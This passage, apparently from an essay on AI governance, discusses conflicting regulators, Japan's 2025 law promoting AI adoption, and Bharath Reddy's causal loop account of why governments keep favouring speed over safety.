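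Rival agencies can also give conflicting orders. A columnist for Government Executive recalled that in the early 1980s one American agency told chocolate makers to install sound baffling to protect workers' hearing, while another insisted on stainless steel machinery for hygiene. Farber and O'Connell cite a more serious case, the 9/11 Commission's finding that rivalry among intelligence agencies had harmed national security. They admit they cannot say definitively when conflict does more good than harm.

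Freeman and Rossi (2012) argue that merging agencies will not solve the problems of overlapping duties. They recommend formal agreements, required consultation and joint rules instead. Carrigan's work on offshore oil suggests that splitting an agency can weaken its coordination.

The case for several overseers mainly supports having separate bodies, each with a clear aim. It gives much less support to putting both aims in one office, as the EU has done with its AI Office, because there the people who might object to a decision work for the people who made it. Internal dissent can still help, and Farber and O'Connell give the example of the US State Department's "Dissent Channel," but staff at an outside agency have less to fear from disagreeing.

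### Japan's consistent policy of promotion

None of these defences excuses every contradiction. But removing a contradiction doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. Cutting the model review from President Trump's June 2 order would have made the order more consistent, but the government would have lost its scheme for testing new models. Even if the EU's delay was a repair, it reduced protection in the meantime.

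Japan has gone further towards consistency than most countries. In May 2025 its parliament passed a law promoting AI research, development and use. KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* summarises a review of the policy by Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo. They explain that the government worried more about the consequences of not using AI than about the risks of using it. Japan had adopted AI more slowly than other advanced economies. It was short of workers in farming, nursing, construction, retail and logistics, and the engineers who maintained its ageing computer systems were close to retirement.

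The instruments suit that goal fairly well. The prime minister chairs a headquarters meant to stop ministries from working against each other, and Japanese companies generally follow voluntary guidelines. After the law passed, personal use of generative AI rose sharply, and the share of firms trying it approached international levels. Some of this growth would probably have happened anyway, since generative AI was also spreading in countries without such a law.

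Public trust in AI was notably low when Japan chose this policy, and the summary does not report how trust changed afterward. If it stayed low while use rose, people will adopt AI they don't much trust, and governments can't rely on the need for trust to make them careful.

Even judged by its own aims, the policy has limits. Small and medium-sized firms still lag behind large ones in putting AI to real use. Wang explains that promotion lowers the cost of trying AI but doesn't supply the money, technical staff or managerial authority needed to replace old systems. In July 2026 the government adopted a new plan that focuses on how organisations work and make decisions.

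The more serious limit concerns safety. Wang and Yokoyama caution that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare, high-impact events. A company that values its reputation may follow advice about everyday faults, which its customers will notice, but still neglect the risk of a disaster that has never happened. They also worry that writing the promotion of AI into law could make it harder to regulate later, though the government revises its plan every year and can change it without amending the law. Japan's policy is therefore more coherent than many others but may still leave people exposed to the worst risks, and a government that cared only about speed could have an even more coherent policy.

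### Why the contradictions last

If contradictory policies often work badly, one might expect governments to fix them. Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, has tried to explain why they don't. Reddy (2026), in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, uses a causal loop diagram, which shows how changes in one thing lead to changes in others and eventually feed back to the start. (He discloses that he used Claude to brainstorm it.)

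The central idea is "creative insecurity," a term from Mark Taylor's book *The Politics of Innovation*. It means that military or economic threats from abroad lead rival groups at home to unite behind spending on technology. In the loop Reddy calls the Build Race, insecurity leads to industrial policy, which attracts investment. That investment makes AI more capable, and other countries then feel less secure. In the Sinking Floor loop, the same insecurity makes governments avoid binding commitments, so international agreements are weak, nobody trusts them, and everyone remains insecure.

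The Lagging Brake works against both. When AI causes visible harm, the public demands oversight and governments regulate. But harm takes time to appear, lobbying grows with investment, and regulators struggle to keep track of capable models once thousands of companies are deploying them. Reddy suggests that a shocking event or better monitoring could strengthen the brake.

| Part of the diagram | Link | Reddy's evidence |
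|---|---|---|
| Build Race | Insecurity leads to investment and more capable AI | None given |
| Build Race | More capable AI increases other countries' insecurity | None given |
| Sinking Floor | Insecurity makes governments avoid binding commitments | The AI summits |
| Sinking Floor | Weak agreements keep insecurity high | None given |
| Lagging Brake | Visible harm leads to regulation | None given |
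| Lagging Brake | Lobbying and the spread of models weaken regulation | None given |
| Ways to change course | A shocking event speeds up regulation | Anthropic's Mythos model |
| Ways to change course | Better monitoring speeds up the response | None given |

Some of the links without evidence are easy to believe. Hardly anyone doubts that investment makes AI more capable. The claim that insecurity weakens rules also has support elsewhere, since Trump put off signing his order in May to avoid threatening America's lead over China.

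The summits are a less convincing example. Reddy says the two most capable states walked away in Paris in 2025, but the two governments that declined to sign the declaration there were the United States and Britain, and China signed it. The declarations did grow weaker, but that could be because each host wanted something different from its summit.

The American response to Mythos supports the idea that a shock can speed up government action, since officials reacted to what the model could do without waiting for a disaster. But the review they set up was voluntary. Better monitoring has a similar limit in Britain, where the institute can't stop a release.

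The diagram shows the direction of each effect but not its size, so it can't show whether the brake could ever overcome the two races. It is also better at explaining why governments favour speed than why they keep promising safety, since a government that cared only about the race could stop talking about risk. Brunsson's theory explains the promises, because a government that needs public support has a reason to keep making them.

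International rivalry can't be the whole explanation. New York City's hiring law sets no limit on bias, even though the city isn't competing with China to build AI.
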